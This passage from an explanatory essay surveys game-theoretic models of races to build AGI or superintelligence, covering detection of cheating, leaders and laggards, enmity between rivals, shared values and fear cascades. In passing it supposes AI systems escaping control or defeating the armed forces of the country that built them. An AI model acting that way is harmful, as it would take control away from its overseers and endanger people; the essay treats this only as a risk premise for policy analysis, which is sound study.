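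If the rival noticed cheating immediately, two well-matched sides would each have about a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the agreement would be stable. A side that cheated unnoticed for long enough might raise its chance above 74 per cent. But if the chance of catastrophe were above one third, even a side that was certain to beat its rival wouldn't benefit from cheating.

By the same formula, a side that is already ahead, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, would prefer the agreement only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the side that is behind could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive. They admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Correcting this assumption would make cheating more tempting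 in some cases.

Detection matters even more if racing is profitable before AGI arrives. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something while they wait. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and a country that races alone earns an extra 0.2 in each year before it arrives. If the rival never noticed, the racing country could expect nine such years, worth 1.8 in total. The shared harm would then have to exceed 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 to deter that country from racing.

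Now suppose the rival notices after a year, both race from then on, and neither earns anything extra. The cheat gets a 10 per cent chance of the 1.6 gain from racing alone and a 90 per cent chance of 0.2 in profit, worth 0.34 together. It still suffers the full harm, because somebody is racing when AGI arrives. A harm of just over 0.34 is now enough to deter it, so with these numbers quick detection does as much for restraint as a tenfold increase in the danger.

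### Does a second racer add to the danger?

In the models so far, one racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tests how much the results depend on this assumption. In his game, a side that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both sides.

Suppose the damage adds up, so that each side suffers 2r if both start. Starting then brings a side a benefit of 1 and additional damage of r, whatever the rival does. When r is 3/4, each side gains 1/4 by starting, but each loses 1/2 if both start, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, the added damage exceeds the benefit, so restraint is best whatever the rival does, and neither side needs to know or trust anything about the other. When r is 1/4, both sides are better off if both start than if neither does.

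If two starts do no more damage than one, r = 3/2 gives a different game. A side that starts gets −1/2 whatever its rival does. A side that holds back gets 0 if its rival also holds back and −3/2 if its rival starts. This is a stag hunt, and the required trust, meaning the lowest probability of the rival holding back at which restraint is worthwhile, is 1/r, or 67 per cent.

Conitzer compares the situation to two people who like candles and rent a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either apartment will burn down the whole building. Either tenant would give up candles if they lived there alone. But a tenant whose neighbour lights candles anyway faces the same risk of fire whatever they do, so they may as well light them too. He thinks the most likely way to reach this odd equilibrium is through habit, if both tenants used to light tiny, safe candles and now only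 large ones are available.

A second starter adds no further damage if the danger comes from something all the systems share, for example if either every system that improves itself will escape control or none will. It adds nearly as much damage as the first if the danger comes from separate mistakes. Two companies that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster would together have a 19 per cent chance. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second starter adds only a fifth as much damage as the first, r must be above 5 for restraint to be best whatever the rival does. When r is between 1 and 5, the game is still a stag hunt.

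The kind of danger matters as well as its size. A company that fears its own mistakes may have enough reason to slow down even if its rivals don't. Common knowledge is more useful when companies fear a flaw that all their systems would share, because holding back alone would then do little to protect a company.

### When one side is ahead

Real rivals are seldom evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that pauses can still get there first, so pausing in this model is closer to pacing than to a permanent halt. The winner's system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if that state raced, and no such risk if it paused.

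In the starkest case, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state C. If two evenly matched states both pause, each can expect 0.5. The case also assumes little uncertainty about the technology, so a state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. It can then expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore an equilibrium even if a catastrophe is only about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause even when its rival races, C would have to be about 8.9.

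Their formulas also give the thresholds for a leader that would win 90 per cent of the time if both states chose the same policy:

| A state pauses if C is at least | Evenly matched | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.7 |
| When its rival races | 8.9 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from extra speed, while the laggard has much more to gain by cutting corners. With C at 2, two evenly matched states could agree to pause, but here the leader would pause and the laggard would race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

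A big lead therefore raises the danger needed for both states to pause, from 1.6 to 3.7. But at 3.7 trust is no longer a problem, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, is better off pausing too. For evenly matched states, trust remains a problem until C reaches 8.9.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the median forecast of extinction was about 5 per cent, but many researchers gave higher odds of a wider class of disasters. The figure is a reasonable assumption, but they did not measure it. In the model, a state that races at lower risk also gains less speed. Evenly matched states would need a C of about 2.9 for a mutual pause if the risk were 5 per cent, but only about 0.6 if it were 30 per cent.

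Uncertainty about the technology also favors restraint, because it reduces how much cutting corners improves a state's chances of winning. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the threshold for evenly matched states from 1.6 to about 0.8. Better forecasts of what it takes to build superintelligence could therefore make a race more likely.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for wanting superintelligence are also reasons to fear a race for it, even though a bigger prize would seem to justify a bigger risk. The case for an American race assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. It also assumes that states understand this and put their own survival first.

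If so, a rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, none of them comfortable for someone who wants to race:

- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given the data centres, energy and staff it would need.
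- The rival expects to win, which means the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Losing control of AI would also be worse on these assumptions. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could defeat those of the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give its owner such a lead over everyone else's AI, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

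In terms of the RAND model, Katzke and Futerman argue that the harm c rises with the first-mover advantage. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, though they list a link between them as a possible extension of their model. But Katzke and Futerman don't show that the harm rises faster than the gain, as it would have to for a prisoner's dilemma to become a stag hunt. Their argument is also weaker for a country that wants only a modest military or commercial lead, because such a lead would frighten its rivals less.

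*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether winning the race would bring as large an advantage as it seems to. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, who could steal its AI models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. The paper also argues that racing undermines the research that is supposed to make AI safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

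They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust its payoffs as their argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it seems | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

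Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the table still shows how each argument changes the payoffs. Their argument about danger lowers only the payoff for a mutual race, which leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. Their doubts about domination make racing alone no better than mutual restraint. Restraint becomes strictly better only when they add the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, which rivals would get only if they started cooperating. Subtracting more for danger could have the same effect, and they acknowledge that a disaster such as extinction may be much worse than their numbers indicate.

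They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country's own decision to race could provoke its rival into racing. In October 2026 both authors, now writing with Matthew Rendall, still argued that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### When rivals judge the danger differently

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives a reason why alarm may not spread. Policymakers have no experience or concrete evidence of superintelligence, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Experts also disagree with one another. In the 2023 survey, only 40 per cent of researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043.

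Suppose one country in the RAND model estimates the harm at 3 and the other estimates it at 1. The less worried country will race whatever its rival does, because 1 is less than the gain of 1.6. The more worried country would rather race than hold back alone, so it races too. The outcome therefore depends on the lower estimate, even if the higher one is correct.

Common knowledge of such a disagreement can do harm. If the worried country thought its rival was 60 per cent likely to share its fears and hold back, it could hold back too, since it needs a probability of only 53 per cent. If it then learned that its rival did not share its fears, it would race.

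The worried country could instead compensate its rival for holding back. The relaxed country expects 6.6 from racing alone and 6 from mutual restraint, so compensation of slightly more than 0.6 would persuade it. The worried country would be left with about 5.4, much better than the 3 it expects from a mutual race. The compensation could be money, technology or a concession on another issue, as long as the worried country can withhold it if its rival races.

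### When leaders rank the outcomes differently

Two leaders can agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about how bad it would be. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States cares above all about survival but builds superintelligence anyway. It believes that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of a loss of control that threatens humanity, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, so it chooses the 10 per cent risk. To hold back, it would need to be at least 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

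Some people rank these outcomes very differently. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A state led by someone with his views would hold back even if the danger were much smaller.

A leader's personal interests may also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that people in government face contests of their own, such as the next election, which reward short-term decisions. An old leader who hoped AI would cure ageing might see little difference between dying in a disaster and dying without the cure. If he thought disaster only as bad as winning was good, the build-or-not model implies that he would stop at a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while his colleagues who thought it nine times as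 bad would stop at 10 per cent.

### Dangers too small to stop a race

A danger can be serious enough that a race leaves everyone worse off, but not serious enough to prevent the race. In the RAND example, this is true of any harm between 0 and 1.6. With a harm of 1, both countries race and get 5 each, instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. As in any prisoner's dilemma, more knowledge doesn't help, and verification on its own would only confirm that the rival was racing. The countries need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 0.6 for racing alone.

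Safety research can therefore leave both rivals worse off, because reducing the danger can end their restraint. In the build-or-not example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, two rivals that trust each other can both hold back and get a payoff of 0. Suppose researchers then find a way to cut the chance to 5 per cent, and everyone knows it. That is below the 10 per cent threshold, so both sides now build. Their chances of winning and losing cancel out, but the remaining risk lowers each side's average payoff by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

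## How do shared values change the incentives to race?

When a danger is too small to stop a race, a change in what the rivals care about might help them, even though knowing more about the danger doesn't. Two pairs of rivals can face the same technology and the same chance of disaster but have different incentives to race because they value the outcomes differently.

Values can change the payoffs in at least three ways. A side may care less about who wins the race, it may care about everyone a disaster would harm, or it may think that building or using the technology is wrong in itself. These differences matter in the AGI race modelled by Abraham and colleagues. In the earlier example, first place was worth 10 and second place 2, and a country gained 1.6 by accelerating, so a shared harm of 1 produced a prisoner's dilemma.

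If the countries care less about who wins, second place is worth more to them. Raising its value from 2 to 6 halves the gain from accelerating, to 0.8. That is less than the shared harm of 1, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

Caring about everyone a disaster would harm instead raises the harm a government counts. A government that had counted only the harm to its own citizens might put the harm at 3 once it included everyone else. The gain from accelerating is still 1.6, but restraint is now possible.

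A country that thinks racing is wrong feels guilt or shame whenever it races, whatever its rival does, and this reduces what it gains from accelerating.

| What the country cares about | Gain from accelerating | Shared harm | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original values | 1.6 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| It cares less who wins (second place is worth 6) | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| It cares about all the victims (the harm is 3) | 1.6 | 3 | 53% |
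| It thinks racing is wrong (a price of 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |
| It thinks racing is very wrong (a price of 2) | −0.4 | 1 | None |

However much a country cares about the victims, it still needs to trust its rival not to race, because if the rival races, the harm will happen anyway. Caring less about who wins removes the need for trust only if the country doesn't care at all. A strong enough moral objection to racing also removes it, because the objection applies to the country's own conduct, whatever the rival does.

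A rival that doesn't share such an objection can exploit it in a prisoner's dilemma. There, with a harm of 1, a country that knows its rival will never race does better to race alone and win. In a stag hunt, with a harm of 3, it does better to hold back too, so one country's objection can solve the problem of trust.

A government can object to using a weapon without objecting to building it. Even if it would never fire the weapon first, it may still want one to deter others. Its objection to use then discourages building only by making the weapon less useful.

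The gap between a company's own losses and everybody's is especially wide. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits but costs them nothing else. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they can sustain pacing, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Patience helps too, because a firm that cares more about its distant profits has more to lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the effects of impatience, harm to others and the contest itself.

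### A model of enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The model centers on how much the teams mind losing to one another. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

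In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model excludes teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

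Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI is safe with probability s and the team prefers its own safe success to a rival's by e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε that the team's AI causes a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

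With µ at 0.5, the results are:

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger can disappear even if some enmity between the teams remains. Two teams need to reduce their enmity only to 0.25, but five would have to reach 0.1. When skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher µ), the race is safe at higher levels of enmity. The race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, but lower enmity does not increase the risk in any version of the model.

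Enmity in this model measures how bad losing is relative to disaster, so it can fall without the rivals liking each other any better. A side that values winning at 1, losing at −1 and disaster at −9 has an enmity of 0.2, because losing is 2 points worse than winning and disaster is 10 points worse. If it came to value disaster at −99, its enmity would fall to 0.02, though it would dislike its rival as much as ever. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, so its enmity is 1.

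Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging teams into joint projects. A merger would also reduce the number of teams. Their model shows what would happen if enmity fell, but it doesn't test whether these measures would lower it. It also assumes that all the teams have the same level of enmity and know what that level is.

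### When a safety advance backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches the same conclusion about enmity using a model of a race that unfolds over time. Two states are learning to control a new technology, with one ahead at the start. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or gamble on the most powerful version it can build. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology safely and win. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

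In this model, more enmity either raises the chance of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

As in the build-or-not model, a safety advance can end the rivals' restraint. Friendlier rivals can be more vulnerable to this because they restrain themselves more to begin with. The table gives the approximate chance that the race ends in disaster, using the other assumptions from the paper's worked example.

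| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Enmity 0.15 | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| 22% | 0% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 0% | 17% | 17% |

Suppose researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent. States with an enmity of 0.6 were going to use it anyway, so their chance of disaster falls from 24 to 17 per cent. States with an enmity of 0.3 had considered it too dangerous, but now they both rush to deploy it, and their chance of disaster rises from 4 to 17 per cent. States with an enmity of 0.15 still wait until one of them has mastered the technology, even after the risk is reduced.

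Hostile rivals run at least as much risk in every row, so none of this is a reason to prefer them. Stafford and colleagues do suggest, however, that scientists with a partial advance in safety research should sometimes wait to share it until the research has made a powerful technology much less dangerous, though they warn against applying this too generally.

Enmity also changes which stage of a race is most dangerous. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind tends to wait until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the one behind has a decent chance of winning with the technology it already has, it gambles without waiting, and the danger falls if it catches up.

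### Slowing down and stopping

If rivals care less about who wins, Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Caring less can't make that change in the build-or-not model. If winning is worth 1 and disaster −9, that model becomes a stag hunt only when the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent, however bad it is to lose. A milder loss only reduces how much each side must trust the other to hold back.

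| Value of losing to a rival whose technology works safely | Required trust at a 20% chance of disaster | Both sides prefer a mutual race if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44% | Never |
| 0 | 29% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when both sides hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one country gets AGI even if both hold back. A country that holds back may still come second, and accelerating makes that less likely, so its incentive to race depends partly on how bad second place would be. In the build-or-not model, neither side loses if both hold back, because neither builds. A side considering building alone has to weigh winning against disaster, and needs to consider losing only if its rival might build.

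A slowdown is more like Abraham and colleagues' model, since development continues and somebody will be first, while a ban is more like the build-or-not model. Shared values could therefore stabilise a slowdown at levels of danger where it would otherwise collapse, but they would help a ban mainly by making each side less afraid that the other is cheating.

The table's last column also shows that when losing is worth 0 and the chance of disaster is below 5.3 per cent, the game is a deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint. Between 5.3 and 10 per cent it is still a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side minded losing, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear, but below 10 per cent both would still build and see nothing wrong with it. People outside the race, who would share in the disaster but perhaps not in the prize, might disagree.

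*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, uses the fixed threshold to answer the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and firing it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built AGI and kept it under control. Ash concluded that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent. The essay replies that the fear of losing, however strong, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct in the model, but the fear does raise the trust that restraint requires. If losing were as bad as disaster and the chance of disaster were 20 per cent, the required trust would be 80 per cent.

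In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a pause is closer to pacing than to a ban, a milder loss does lower the threshold for how bad a catastrophe must be before states will pause. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 times as much as a safe win, rather than nothing, two evenly matched states can both pause when a catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 1.6 times. For a state to pause while its rival races, a catastrophe would have to be 5.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 8.9 times.

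Losing a race may become less bad even if no one's values change. Roussel and colleagues treat hostility as only one part of the winner's advantage, which also depends on how much the loser benefits from the winner's technology and how quickly the winner can turn it into military power. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue one type of technology. If two rivals held back under such a deal, their restraint would be weak evidence that common values produce restraint.

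Values can also make winning less attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's example, victory is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and cheating is worth the risk only if the chance of winning is at least 74 per cent. If victory were worth only 1.2 times as much, the chance would have to be at least 93 per cent. At 1.1 times, cheating would not be worth the risk even if victory were certain.

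Reducing rivalry leads to restraint only if something else makes restraint attractive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's payoff is its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. The paper attributes countries' cutting safety to the minimum to this rivalry. But in its formula, a country gains from its own capability even when ψ is zero. Suppose racing adds 1 to a country's capability. If ψ is 2 and both race, each gets −1, so both would be better off if neither raced. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 0.5, so both are better off racing than if neither had. Lower rivalry turns the prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock because the formula includes no shared danger.

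### Shared values that favour racing

Shared values can make rivals worse enemies when both want something only one of them can have. Immanuel Kant mocked this kind of harmony in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), citing a remark attributed to King Francis I of France that he wanted what Emperor Charles V wanted, namely Milan. Two governments that both prize national supremacy are in the same position. Rendall and colleagues warn that if every party placed enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, the race would probably draw time and resources away from safety research.

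Even people who care only about preventing a disaster may race if each thinks the other is more likely to cause one. Suppose two companies don't mind who wins, and each believes that its own AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. If the rival is going to build, joining the race gives a company an even chance of finishing first, which by its own estimate cuts the danger from 20 to 15 per cent. If the rival holds back, building would create a 10 per cent danger where there was none. Restraint is best only if the company thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back.

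In this example, the companies care about humanity but still have trouble trusting each other. Their concern could even make them more determined to win, since a company that cares more about the victims has more reason to keep the technology out of careless hands. Stafford and colleagues include this motive in their model, where a state may deploy a risky technology partly to stop its rival from deploying a riskier one. Rendall and colleagues likewise worry that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. It would help these companies to agree on who can be trusted with the technology, but that is harder than agreeing that disasters are bad.

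### How would rivals know that they share values?

Even values that favour restraint are effective only if other countries know about them. If a country in Abraham and colleagues' model values second place at 6 and puts the harm at 1, it needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. A rival that values second place at only 2 will certainly race, so the first country must be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival shares its values. If it holds back alone, it gets 6.2 instead of the 7 it would get if both raced.

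One commenter in the online discussion *promoting enmity and bad vibes around ai safety* points out that enmity is often one-sided, and that the friendlier side may do worse than if it had treated the other as more of an enemy. In the example, it loses 0.8. But treating a rival as an enemy by mistake also does harm, because two friendly countries that both race get 7 each when they could have had 8.

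The leading AI companies have said for years that they want similar things. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) collects several of their statements. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, which, taken literally, is an enmity of zero. It also wrote that it was concerned late-stage AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. Google DeepMind describes its aim as ensuring that AI benefits everyone.

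OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter left OpenAI to judge which projects met those conditions, and a company can make such a promise sincerely but never find a rival that it thinks qualifies.

Statements like these are easy to make, and a company that cared only about winning would have good reason to make them, since they attract idealistic staff and may persuade rivals to relax. They are more informative when the company also gives up an advantage that a ruthless competitor would want to keep, for example by giving a rival its best safety research or letting outsiders see how far its unreleased models have advanced. The companies' competition doesn't prove that their stated values are false, because sincere companies might also race if they distrusted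 one another. But it does show that common professions of concern for humanity haven't been enough to prevent a race.

### Can enemies become friends?

Game theory usually takes a side's values as given. Constructivism, a school of thought in international relations, holds that states acquire their interests and identities partly through their dealings with one another. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that states learn to treat each other as threats from how others behave towards them, and that they could learn something else even without a world government. In a later essay Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones, the opposite of what a model that counted only the weapons would predict.

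In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguished systems in which states see each other as enemies, as rivals who accept each other's right to exist, and as friends. He thought a common threat could help turn rivals into friends, provided that each trusted the others to restrain themselves. If so, shared danger could help create shared values. Rivals might first hold back out of self-interest, and years of restraint might then change what they want.

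In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues studied how states come to trust each other. They called a group a "security community" if its members were confident that they would settle their disputes without fighting. In some of these communities the members merge under one government, as the American states did, while in others they stay independent, like the United States and Canada. They found that to form a security community, independent states needed compatible political values, the ability to respond quickly to each other's needs and messages, and behaviour that the others could predict. Compatible values were therefore only one of the conditions, and the others are closer to what game theorists mean by trust.

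Realists, who emphasise power and the lack of any authority above states, doubt that a government should ever rely on shared values. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, and that benign intentions can later turn hostile while the power to do harm remains. On this view, a state should be least willing to trust a friend's goodwill when a technology promises its owner a decisive advantage. Joseph Grieco, another realist, accepted in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states worry less about a partner gaining more than they do when the partner is a long-standing ally, but he thought the worry never disappeared. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) starts from the rational calculations of states but is also pessimistic, arguing that uncertainty and the distribution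 of material capacities rule out robust cooperation on novel technologies.

The long peace among the North Atlantic countries fits Deutsch's account, but these countries also traded heavily, had American protection and shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. Scholars still argue about why liberal states so rarely fight one another. Dafoe, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and Bruce Russett have argued that capitalism does not explain it, and Dafoe has also co-written work that links it to women's suffrage. It is therefore hard to say how much of the peace comes from shared values.

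Friendship didn't stop these countries from building dangerous weapons, either. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, when both were American allies. As low enmity would predict, they weren't trying to beat the United States in a race, and the United States didn't threaten war to stop them. But they had an enemy outside the community, and they wanted the standing and independence the bomb would bring. Friendly values among some countries in a race do little to slow it while others keep racing.

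The more important test is whether enmity between the main adversaries can fall. Constructivists point to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev appealed to universal human values, while realists attribute the Cold War's end to the Soviet Union's economic decline. Even if the constructivists are right, such a change may come too slowly. The friendship between Britain and the United States took generations to develop, and a technology race may be over in a few years.

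## Why might rivals who both prefer restraint race anyway?

Two governments may each prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race. Neither can see the other's preferences, so each must consider that the other might race no matter what. Jervis thought this kind of fear escalated partly because leaders didn't understand it, but later work has found that it can escalate even when they understand it perfectly.

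The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

### How a small fear spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) turns Schelling's story into a model in which two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each leader knows how strong their own financial, moral and political reasons against arming are, but not how strong the rival's are. Most leaders would prefer that neither country armed. A few have such weak reasons against arming that they would do it even if they were certain the other country would not.

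Suppose 5 per cent of leaders always arm, and the rest hold back only if they are sure enough that their rival will too. The level of trust they need is spread evenly between 40 and 100 per cent. No leader can be more than 95 per cent sure that a rival will hold back, so leaders who need more trust than that will also arm. This lowers the trust of the remaining leaders, and more of them arm.

| Step | Who arms | Share of leaders |
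|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those who always arm | 5% |
| 2 | Also those who need more than 95% trust | 13% |
| 3 | Also those who need more than 87% | 25% |
| 4 | Also those who need more than 75% | 45% |
| 5 | Also those who need more than 55% | 77% |
| 6 | Everyone | 100% |

In nine out of ten pairs, both leaders would have held back if each had been sure the other would too. But all of the leaders race, so each one's fear that the other would race turns out to be correct.

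If the other 95 per cent of leaders instead needed somewhere between 0 and 90 per cent trust to hold back, the cascade would stop at the first step. Leaders could be 95 per cent sure that a rival would hold back, and nobody except those who always arm would need more than 90 per cent. A race would still be possible, because almost every leader would arm if convinced that the rival would, but it would no longer be inevitable.

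In the model, arming costs a leader c, facing an armed rival without weapons costs d, and arming alone brings a gain of µ. A leader's required trust is therefore (d − c)/(d − µ). The first example corresponds to a d of 100, a µ of 3 and costs that range evenly from 0 to 61. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain under these conditions:

- A leader's own cost reveals nothing about the rival's.
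- Every leader would arm against a rival who was sure to arm, so c is always less than d.
- Some leaders always arm, however few.
- For every possible cost c, the share of leaders with costs no higher than c is at least c/d.

They call the last of these the multiplier condition. When µ is small, the condition means that at least 10 per cent of leaders need about 90 per cent trust or more, at least 30 per cent need about 70 per cent or more, and so on. Each step then has enough nervous leaders to frighten the next group. If the condition fails and µ is small enough, some restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

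The theorem requires a lot of uncertainty about both countries' preferences, so making one country's preferences known can be enough to avoid a race. Suppose everyone knows that country B will hold back if it is at least 80 per cent sure that country A will too. B can be 95 per cent sure that A is not a country that always arms, so B can hold back. A can then hold back as well, unless it is a country that always arms. Common knowledge of one side's motives can therefore prevent a race that common knowledge of the danger would not.

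Baliga and Sjöström (2009) point out in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that leaders who never arm can start a spiral of restraint. Suppose 5 per cent of leaders always arm and 20 per cent never do. The rest hold back only if they are confident enough that their rival will too, and the confidence they need is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Every leader knows there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a rival will hold back. This is enough to persuade the leaders who need the least confidence, and their restraint reassures others. In the only equilibrium, just 20 per cent arm. A known minority of leaders with strong moral objections to arming could therefore restrain many who don't share them.

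### Can talk stop the cascade?

Suppose each leader can make a public but unenforceable statement before deciding whether to arm. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such talk is especially unconvincing in a stag hunt. Even a leader who plans to arm wants the rival to hold back, so every leader has reason to say whatever sounds most reassuring.

Baliga and Sjöström confirm that honesty fails in its simplest form, where tough leaders say "Hawk" and peaceful ones say "Dove". A leader who said "Hawk" would alarm the rival, so the toughest leaders would say "Dove" too, and the message would convey no information. But a less obvious pattern of messages can work.

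Suppose only 1 per cent of leaders always arm, while the required trust of the rest still ranges evenly from 40 to 100 per cent. Without talk, the cascade still reaches everyone, though it takes longer. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations divide the leaders as follows:

| Leader | Required trust | Share of leaders | Says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Above 95%, including those who always arm | 9% | Dove |
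| Fairly tough | 90% to 95% | 9% | Hawk |
| Normal | Below 90% | 82% | Dove |

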